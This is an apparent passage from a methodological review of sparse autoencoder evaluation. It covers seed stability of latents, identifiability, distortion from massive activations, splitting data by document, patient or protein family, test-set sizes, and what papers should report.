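Researchers can also train an SAE twice and compare the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose used the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the greatest total similarity between directions:

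$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, and latent B has 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y. X is the nearest neighbour of both latents, but the one-to-one pairing matches A with Y and B with X, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder pairings agreed and both similarities were high, a rule that Ghosh and colleagues also used.

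Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it. Ghosh and colleagues found that more data also increased the overlap. Matching latents by nearest neighbour gave almost the same share, so the matching method doesn't explain the low figures.

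Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but many unshared ones also had good explanations. One unshared latent fires on "the" and similar words in formal and legal language, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.91. Its partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.27, and the partner's explanation was about punctuation. A score of 0.91 on new passages is good evidence about where this latent fires, but another training run might not have produced the latent.

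### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the unshared latents are noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, again with identical data. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about a tenth in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required encoder directions to match and studied different models.

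The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for their lower firing rates. More training didn't eliminate them, and their share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

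Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs often describe the same region of activation space using different axes. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds consistently recovered the other 80 features. The directions they learned within the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the runs agreed considerably better on the plane itself.

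In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents captured another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as they captured the first SAE's own. But these directions span a subspace with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably even by chance. The team says its results support one mechanism but don't prove that it explains every unstable latent.

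Stability across seeds does distinguish a trained model from a random one. On a randomly initialized GPT-2, most latents did not reappear, though their detection scores could still be high. But agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a latent is right. The narrow latents that Makelov and colleagues found on the name-completion task were also more alike across seeds than expected by chance.

### Identifiability

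Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would always lead to the same solution. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define identifiability for two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution. Their decoder directions must nearly match, and so must their latent values on practically every input, after some reordering of the latents and possibly some sign changes. Because the definition assumes unlimited data, collecting more text won't help an SAE design that fails it.

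Two SAEs can learn the same directions and still explain the same token with different latents. Suppose both have learned exactly the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and each can use two latents per token. The activation $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first two directions and also $\sqrt{2}$ times the third. One SAE can therefore explain the token with the first two latents and the other with only the third, and both have zero error on any test set. Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries with this kind of ambiguity exist in general.

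Their remedy is a condition on the decoder matrix $D$:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

If two sets of latent values $z_1$ and $z_2$ give the same reconstruction, then $D(z_1 - z_2) = 0$. With $\delta$ below 1, the left-hand inequality then implies that $z_1 = z_2$. In the example, the difference is $(1, 1, -\sqrt{2})$, which has a squared length of 4 but a reconstruction of zero, so the condition fails. Checking every combination of latents is infeasible, so the team requires the condition only for combinations that occur in the data. The proof also requires latents to occur in varied enough combinations. The team reports that its modified TopK SAEs are more stable and reconstruct activations better than the standard version.

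### One direction that dominates the score

Explained variance can mislead even as a measure of reconstruction. Some language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction, the first principal component.

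Let $w_1$ be that direction's share of the variance. The fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, $U$, is a weighted average:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{first}}$ is close to zero and

$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

If the dominant direction accounts for 99 per cent of the variance ($w_1 = 0.99$), an SAE that captures it fully but misses half of the remaining variance still explains 99.5 per cent of the total. On held-out text, the SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. A different split can't correct this, because new text produces the same massive activations.

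Some of that 33 per cent may come from a lack of training data, though the formula holds whatever the cause of the error. Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million activations, using each about 16 times on average. That is about 350 distinct activations per latent for Qwen, well below the 1,200 that Koriagin and colleagues' replay experiments suggest.

The dominant direction also distorts judgements about which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run. Among 50 latents picked at random, about 27 would typically have no match.

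A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the dominant direction is $(1, 0)$ and an SAE rebuilds it from two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, whose second components cancel. Removing one latent leaves an error of 0.8 in a direction unrelated to the signal, so the latent appears important. An SAE trained from another seed can use a different pair that cancels equally well. A sparsity penalty on the size of latent values discourages such pairs, because the pair needs values totalling 2 to rebuild $(1.2, 0)$, while a single aligned latent needs 1.2. Adding such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent.

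Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The share across all latents remained at 44–68 per cent, so massive activations don't explain seed dependence in general.

The problem varies between models and between SAEs. It barely affects several widely used collections, including Google's first Gemma Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, where the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2 to 5 per cent higher than the reported error. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside that direction was about twice the reported error.

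### Which check answers which failure?

| Possible failure | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The measure gives high scores without learning | Score an SAE with frozen random parts, or one trained on a randomized model | The baseline scores about as well |
| One direction dominates reconstruction | Remove that direction and recompute explained variance | The score falls sharply |
| Good reconstruction hides the wrong latents | Train the same SAE design on synthetic data with known features | It explains much of the variance but recovers few features |
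| The latents depend on the starting weights | Retrain on the same data with other seeds | Many latents have no close match |
| The latents depend on the sample of text | Retrain on a disjoint half of the data | Fewer latents match than between seeds on the same data |

Random baselines act as controls for a whole SAE, much as matched controls do for single latents in an ablation test. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data as any new design and reporting the gap between them and the new design on each measure, rather than a single overall verdict.

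Of these checks, retraining on a disjoint half of the text tests data reuse most directly. The seed studies above gave every run the same data, so they don't include this check. It requires three SAEs with different seeds, two trained on one half of the text and the third on the other half. If the first two share 42 per cent of their latents, but each shares only 30 per cent with the third, the 12-point difference is an estimate of how much the sample of text matters.

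Comparing SAEs trained on separate halves of the data could expose problems with individual latents that average scores don't reveal. A latent that had memorized five unrelated tokens in one half would almost certainly have no counterpart in an SAE trained on the other. A missing counterpart wouldn't prove memorization, though, because a real but rare feature might occur too seldom in the other half for an SAE to learn it.

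## How should the data be divided, and how large must each part be?

Researchers should divide their text by document into four parts before any training starts: one to train the SAE, one to choose settings and thresholds, one to explain and select latents, and one for the final test. The test part must be separate from the other three. Overlap among those three can lead to worse choices, but it doesn't bias the final score. For example, a researcher who tunes on training text may pick an SAE that memorized it, but the test score would still correctly show that the SAE performs poorly on new text.

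### A procedure

1. Group documents that are copies or near-copies of each other, and assign each group to one part by a fixed rule. A hash function, for instance, turns a group's name into a number that looks random but never changes. Numbers ending in 000 to 699 could mean training, 700 to 719 tuning, 720 to 859 explaining and selecting, and 860 to 999 the test. Every program can apply this rule, whatever order it reads the corpus in.
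2. Train the SAEs on the first part.
3. Compare settings on the second part, and set any firing threshold there.
4. Freeze the chosen SAE. On the third part, collect examples, write explanations, pick latents and choose steering strengths.
5. Write down the latents, explanations and measures, then run the test once.

If researchers change the method because of the test result, the test set has become tuning data, and they need new test text for the revised study.

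With 710 million tokens, the rule above gives about 500 million for training, 14 million for tuning and 100 million for each of the other parts. In general, it makes more sense to size each part by how much text its step needs than by a fixed percentage. The 60/20/20 split of 1,200 sequences described earlier, for example, left too little text to test many of the concepts.

Some measures need less separation than others:

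| Measure | Keep the test data separate from | Reuse that does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| L0 and firing rates | Training text, if rare latents matter | Training text, for the average of a large single-pass SAE |
| Explained variance, loss recovered | Training and tuning text | Text used only to explain latents |
| Automated interpretability | Examples used to write explanations or pick latents, and training text if rare latents matter | Writing the explanations from training text |
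| Sparse probing | Labelled examples used to rank latents or to fit and choose the probe | Probably SAE training on the same prompts without labels |
| Absorption | Words used to fit the letter classifier and find the main latents | SAE training text, since almost any corpus contains the common words |
| Ablation, steering, RAVEL | Prompts used to pick latents or set the strength | SAE training text, since the training loss ignores the model's output |
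| Unlearning | Questions used to choose the settings | SAE training on general text |
| Sensitivity | Snippets shown to the model that writes the new texts | Collecting those snippets from training text |

### Documents are the unit of division

Tokens from the same document are related, so splitting tokens at random puts similar activations in different parts. Whole documents have to be assigned to parts before the program cuts long ones into passages or joins short ones together. Otherwise, two chapters of one book can end up in different parts.

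Shared context also affects error bars. If each passage has $m$ tokens and the errors of two tokens in the same passage have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average over all tokens is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If passages are 128 tokens long and the correlation between tokens in the same passage is 0.1, the variance of the estimated mean is 13.7 times what it would be if the tokens were independent. A test set of 1,000 such passages then carries about as much information as 9,300 independent tokens, and a confidence interval that treats all 128,000 tokens as independent is 3.7 times too narrow.

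Near-duplicates are separate documents with mostly the same text, such as two printings of a press release. One way to find them is to list every run of five consecutive words in each document and divide the number of runs that two documents share by the number that occur in either. Changing one word in the middle of a 300-word release alters five of its 296 runs, so the two versions score 291/301, or 0.97. Comparing all pairs is too slow for a large corpus, but hashing can find the likely matches.

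Some documents share only part of their text. Many code files open with the same licence, so Karvonen and colleagues drop the first 150 characters of each GitHub file in their probing tests, which they call a crude way to avoid licence headers. Removing all repeated text makes the test set less like the real corpus, so a researcher interested in ordinary web text could report the score with and without the repeated text.

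### Patients in medical data

Medical data should be split by patient, because scans from the same patient resemble one another. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to look for signs of future disease in abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They trained the SAEs and searched for associations on 14,652 patients, and kept another 3,667 patients from the same institution out of every stage of discovery. A language model wrote each explanation of a latent from 20 cases in the first group that strongly activated the latent and 20 that didn't. It then had to sort 40 shuffled cases from the second group into the same two categories, using only the explanation.

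The search covered 604,185 pairs of a latent and a disease, and 4,463 passed a Bonferroni correction. Of these, 69.3 per cent also passed a less strict threshold in the held-out patients.

Holland and colleagues divided the patients carefully, but their significance tests treat every scan as independent, even though the first group's 20,391 scans came from 14,652 patients. In the worst case, repeat scans add no information, and a z-value of 5.4, which only just passes the correction, would be 4.5 at most. The held-out test has the same problem, but it still protects against lucky selections because no patient is in both groups.

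Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 images cut from 1,844 scans, about 490 per scan. Neighbouring images show nearly the same slice of the body, so a random split of images would have been almost useless. The team withheld all scans from three of the ten institutions as a test set and split the remaining scans 80/20 for training and validation.

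Their test of the latents' descriptions does reuse images. One model wrote a description from five images that activated a latent, and a judge then saw the same five images and tried to pick that description out of five. In one of the two image models studied, the judge chose correctly for 83 of 100 latents. This is evidence that the descriptions fit those images and are distinctive, but other images that activate the latent could contradict them.

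### Families in protein data

*InterPLM* (2024) used 5 million randomly chosen protein sequences to train SAEs on a protein language model. To match latents to known biological concepts, the team split 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database, into validation and test sets of 25,000 each. They picked the best latent for each concept on the validation set and reported its score on the test set, so the selection did not inflate the reported score.

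However, the team does not describe grouping the proteins by family. If a family has four members in the sample and each lands in either set at random, a given member has a 7 in 8 chance of having a relative in the other set. The test scores therefore measure how well a latent recognises new proteins, many of which have relatives in the other set. The team also rescaled each latent by its highest value across all 50,000 proteins, so the test half had some influence on the firing thresholds. The effect is probably small because the rescaling used no labels.

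Protein studies outside SAE research show how to separate families. *Rapid and accurate prediction of protein homo-oligomer symmetry using Seq2Symm* clustered structures whose sequences were more than 30 per cent identical over more than 80 per cent of their length, then assigned each of the 19,200 clusters whole to the training, validation or test set. A lower identity threshold produces larger clusters. *Fine-tuning protein language models to understand the functional impact of missense variants* used 20 per cent, which grouped 20,434 human proteins into 7,538 clusters.

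### How large must the test part be?

A latent that fires on a share $p$ of tokens fires about $pN$ times in $N$ tokens. To expect $k$ firings, a researcher needs

$$N = \frac{k}{p}$$

For 100 firings of a latent that is active once per million tokens, that is 100 million tokens. The actual count varies, so a 95 per cent chance of at least 100 firings takes about 117 million. Common test sets are much smaller:

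| Test set | Tokens | Expected firings at one per million | Firing rate that gives 100 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered in SAEBench | 410,000 | 0.4 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Automated interpretability in SAEBench | 2 million | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| L0 in SAEBench | 4.1 million | 4 | 1 in 41,000 |
| The test part proposed above | 100 million | 100 | 1 in a million |

In a sample of 2 million tokens, a latent that fires on one token in a million has a 14 per cent chance of never firing. SAEBench would then count it as dead and leave it out. Even if it fires twice, there are too few examples to write an explanation from some and test it on others. An average score from such a sample therefore leaves out the rare latents, where memorization is most likely.

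Other recent studies use samples of the same size. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to stop SAEs from splitting one concept across several latents. The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and scored explanations for 128 of them using a sample of 2 million tokens. They did separate the examples, writing each explanation from 15 and testing it on 15 new ones.

The firings should also come from different documents. If a latent fires about five times in each document where it fires, 100 firings come from only 20 documents, and finding 100 such documents would take five times as much text.

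Running the subject model once over 100 million tokens of test text takes about a fifth as much computation as running it to produce 500 million training activations, and only the passages where latents fire need to be stored. Researchers without enough computing power for that could test rare latents on fewer firings and accept wider confidence intervals. Using 25 firings instead of 100 doubles the standard error.

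Average reconstruction scores require much less text, since every token contributes to them. The size of the test set also affects how many findings are confirmed. Holland and colleagues confirmed 69.3 per cent of their associations in 3,667 patients from the original institution and 74.3 per cent in 17,224 patients at a different hospital. They attribute the difference to the larger number of patients.

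### An experiment with two halves

To measure the effect of reuse directly, a researcher can split the documents at random into halves A and B, train one SAE on each, and score both SAEs on both halves. Let $S(A,B)$ be the score of the SAE trained on A when tested on B. The estimate of the generalization gap is

$$G = \frac{S(A,A) - S(A,B) + S(B,B) - S(B,A)}{2}$$

Suppose each score is the sum of a constant, the quality of the SAE $q$, the easiness of the text $e$, and a bonus $g$ that applies only when the SAE is tested on its own training text. Then

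$$S(A,A) - S(A,B) = g + e_A - e_B, \qquad S(B,B) - S(B,A) = g + e_B - e_A$$

The quality of each SAE cancels within each difference, and the easiness of the text cancels when the two differences are added, so $G = g$.

With invented numbers for explained variance:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Trained on B | 0.710 | 0.706 |

The SAE trained on half A scores 0.012 higher on A than on B, and the SAE trained on half B scores 0.004 lower on B than on A. Both score higher on A because its text is easier, which distorts each difference as a measure of overfitting. Averaging the two differences cancels this effect and gives an estimate of (0.012 − 0.004)/2, or 0.004.

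A single pair of SAEs isn't enough, because training is partly random. Suppose five pairs with different seeds give gaps of 0.004, 0.003, 0.005, 0.004 and 0.006 (again invented). The mean is 0.0044, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.003 to 0.006. This interval reflects only the randomness of training. To include the choice of test documents, the researcher can draw documents with replacement from each half, recompute all four scores, repeat this 1,000 times, and use the middle 95 per cent of the results as an interval. Drawing a few new pairs of halves and retraining would show how much the choice of training documents matters.

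Each SAE is trained on only half of the text, so the measured gap is larger than it would be for an SAE trained on all of it. If the gap is inversely proportional to the amount of data, as in the earlier regression formula, the full SAE's gap would be about half as large.

The same experiment can reveal memorization in rare latents. Researchers can run the SAE trained on A over both halves in full and select the latents that fire in exactly five documents. If such a latent is no more likely to fire on training documents than on others, the chance that all five are in A is 1 in 32. If all five are in A for 1 latent in 5, many of these latents depend on their training sample. Reading their examples would help distinguish memorization from a real but rare topic.

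The formula also works for later steps, such as testing explanations. If the SAE was trained on other text, $S(A,B)$ could be the average score of explanations written from A and tested on B. The result would measure how much scores rise when researchers test explanations on the examples used to write them.

### When data is scarce

Cross-fitting uses every example for both selection and testing, but never for both in the same round. Suppose a researcher has 200 labelled prompts and an SAE trained on other text. The researcher splits the prompts into five groups of 40, picks a latent using four groups, and tests it on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once, so the five results together cover all 200 prompts.

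Related examples have to stay in the same group. *Prediction of antibiotic resistance mechanisms using a protein language model* clustered proteins by similarity and kept each cluster within one of five groups. It built versions of the dataset with similarity limits from 0.4 to 0.9 to test its method on close and distant relatives. Holland and colleagues also used five-fold cross-fitting when they adjusted their associations for confounding variables. They again treated each scan as an independent observation, so one patient's scans could be in both the fitting and the test folds unless the researchers formed the folds by patient.

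Cross-fitting evaluates the procedure for picking a latent, because each round may pick a different one. If four of five rounds pick the same latent, that is some evidence that the choice is stable. Retraining the SAE in each round makes the results harder to interpret, because each round produces a different set of latents. It still works for scores of the whole procedure, such as explained variance or the accuracy of each round's best latent.

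Repeating a split many times makes the result depend less on any one division of the data. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* trains SAEs on 10 examples, which takes little enough compute that the training could be repeated on 50 separate sets of 10 from the same collection of 500, with each SAE tested on the other 490. The spread of the 50 scores would show how much the choice of 10 matters. It wouldn't be a confidence interval for new data, because all the rounds use the same 500 examples.

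Sometimes a study has enough data but uses the wrong split. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma split 10,000 images 80/10/10 into training, validation, and test sets, then used the test images to find the images that activated each latent most strongly, to choose eight latents by eye, and to ablate them. Choosing the latents on the 1,000 validation images would have kept the test images held out for the ablations without requiring more data.

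### Public SAEs with unknown training text

Researchers who use someone else's SAE may know which corpus it was trained on but not which documents. For held-out evaluation, the safest choice is text written after the SAE's release, because neither the SAE nor the subject model can have trained on it, apart from older passages that it quotes or copies. Another option is a corpus that the SAE's developers didn't use, though two web corpora can contain the same pages.

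Both options bring in distribution shift, since newer text has new names and topics and another corpus has a different mix of text. A second SAE, trained on neither the old nor the new text, can help to separate shift from memorization. If $P$ is the public SAE and $Q$ the second one, the estimate is

$$\big[S(P,\text{old}) - S(P,\text{new})\big] - \big[S(Q,\text{old}) - S(Q,\text{new})\big]$$

Suppose the public SAE scores 0.800 and 0.770, and the second scores 0.750 and 0.725. The public SAE's score drops by 0.030 and the second's by 0.025, so the text accounts for about 0.025 of the public SAE's drop, leaving 0.005. This is a rough estimate, because unfamiliar text may affect the two SAEs differently.

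A result from Holland and colleagues shows why it helps to test on both kinds of new data. In the discovery group, the odds of a later liver cancer diagnosis were 2.45 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a latent for liver cirrhosis. This odds ratio was 2.55 in held-out patients from the same institution, but 1.73 and 1.64 in the two outside cohorts. Without the test on patients from the same institution, the drop could easily have been mistaken for overfitting.

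An SAE may be applied to a different model from the one it was trained on, as well as to different text. *PSF-Med* (2026) describes using a public SAE from Google's Gemma Scope 2 to study MedGemma, a medical model, and gives the SAE's unexplained variance as 0.54 per cent. For this use, the figure needs to be measured on MedGemma's own activations on medical prompts. It would also help to report the error outside the dominant direction, which Delisle and Tan found to be about twice the overall error in Gemma Scope 2.

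### What common tools do by default

SAELens is a widely used program for training SAEs. Its guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a sample configuration with one dataset and no separate one for evaluation. With this configuration, the explained variance, squared error and dead latents that the program logs during training presumably come from the training corpus. As explained earlier, that is nearly as good as using held-out text unless the run is longer than the dataset and the program starts over. The sample run uses about 123 million tokens, so a user with a larger dataset could keep the documents after that point for testing if the dataset is in random order.

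SAELens can also store activations so that users can try many settings quickly. The autoencoders then all train on the same activations, so users should compare them on a separate set.

By default, SAEBench measures reconstruction on OpenWebText. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on The Pile, so their reconstruction scores come from a different corpus than their training data. Jin and colleagues trained on OpenWebText and used SAEBench's code, so with the default settings they measured reconstruction on their training corpus. Their comparison between methods is fair because all of their SAEs had the same training data, but it would be a mistake to compare their reconstruction scores with those of an SAE trained on The Pile. The SAEBench software package has a configuration file for each test, where users can check the settings.

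Default test sizes may also be too small to distinguish similar SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that SAEBench scores for one fixed SAE vary more with the random seed of the evaluation than researchers assume. It advises against evaluating SAEs with spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation at their standard settings. Even the most reliable measure, a version of sparse probing, was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

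### What a paper should report

A reader needs enough detail to work out which data influenced which result:

- the corpus and version for each part, the rule that assigned documents to parts, and the treatment of near-duplicates
- the number of tokens and of distinct documents in each part, and the number of training passes
- how many settings the researchers tried, and which text they used to choose among them
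- how many latents they considered, how many they dropped for firing too rarely, and the scores for common and rare latents separately
- the reconstruction score on training text as well as on held-out text
- the number of seeds for training and for evaluation, with intervals based on documents, patients or families
- for a public SAE, what its developers disclosed about the training text, and the dates of the test text

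Much of this is easy to provide. SAELens saves the training settings in cfg.json, which Decode Research recommends consulting when copying another SAE's setup. That file doesn't record which latents a researcher looked at before choosing one, so the researcher has to report them in the paper.
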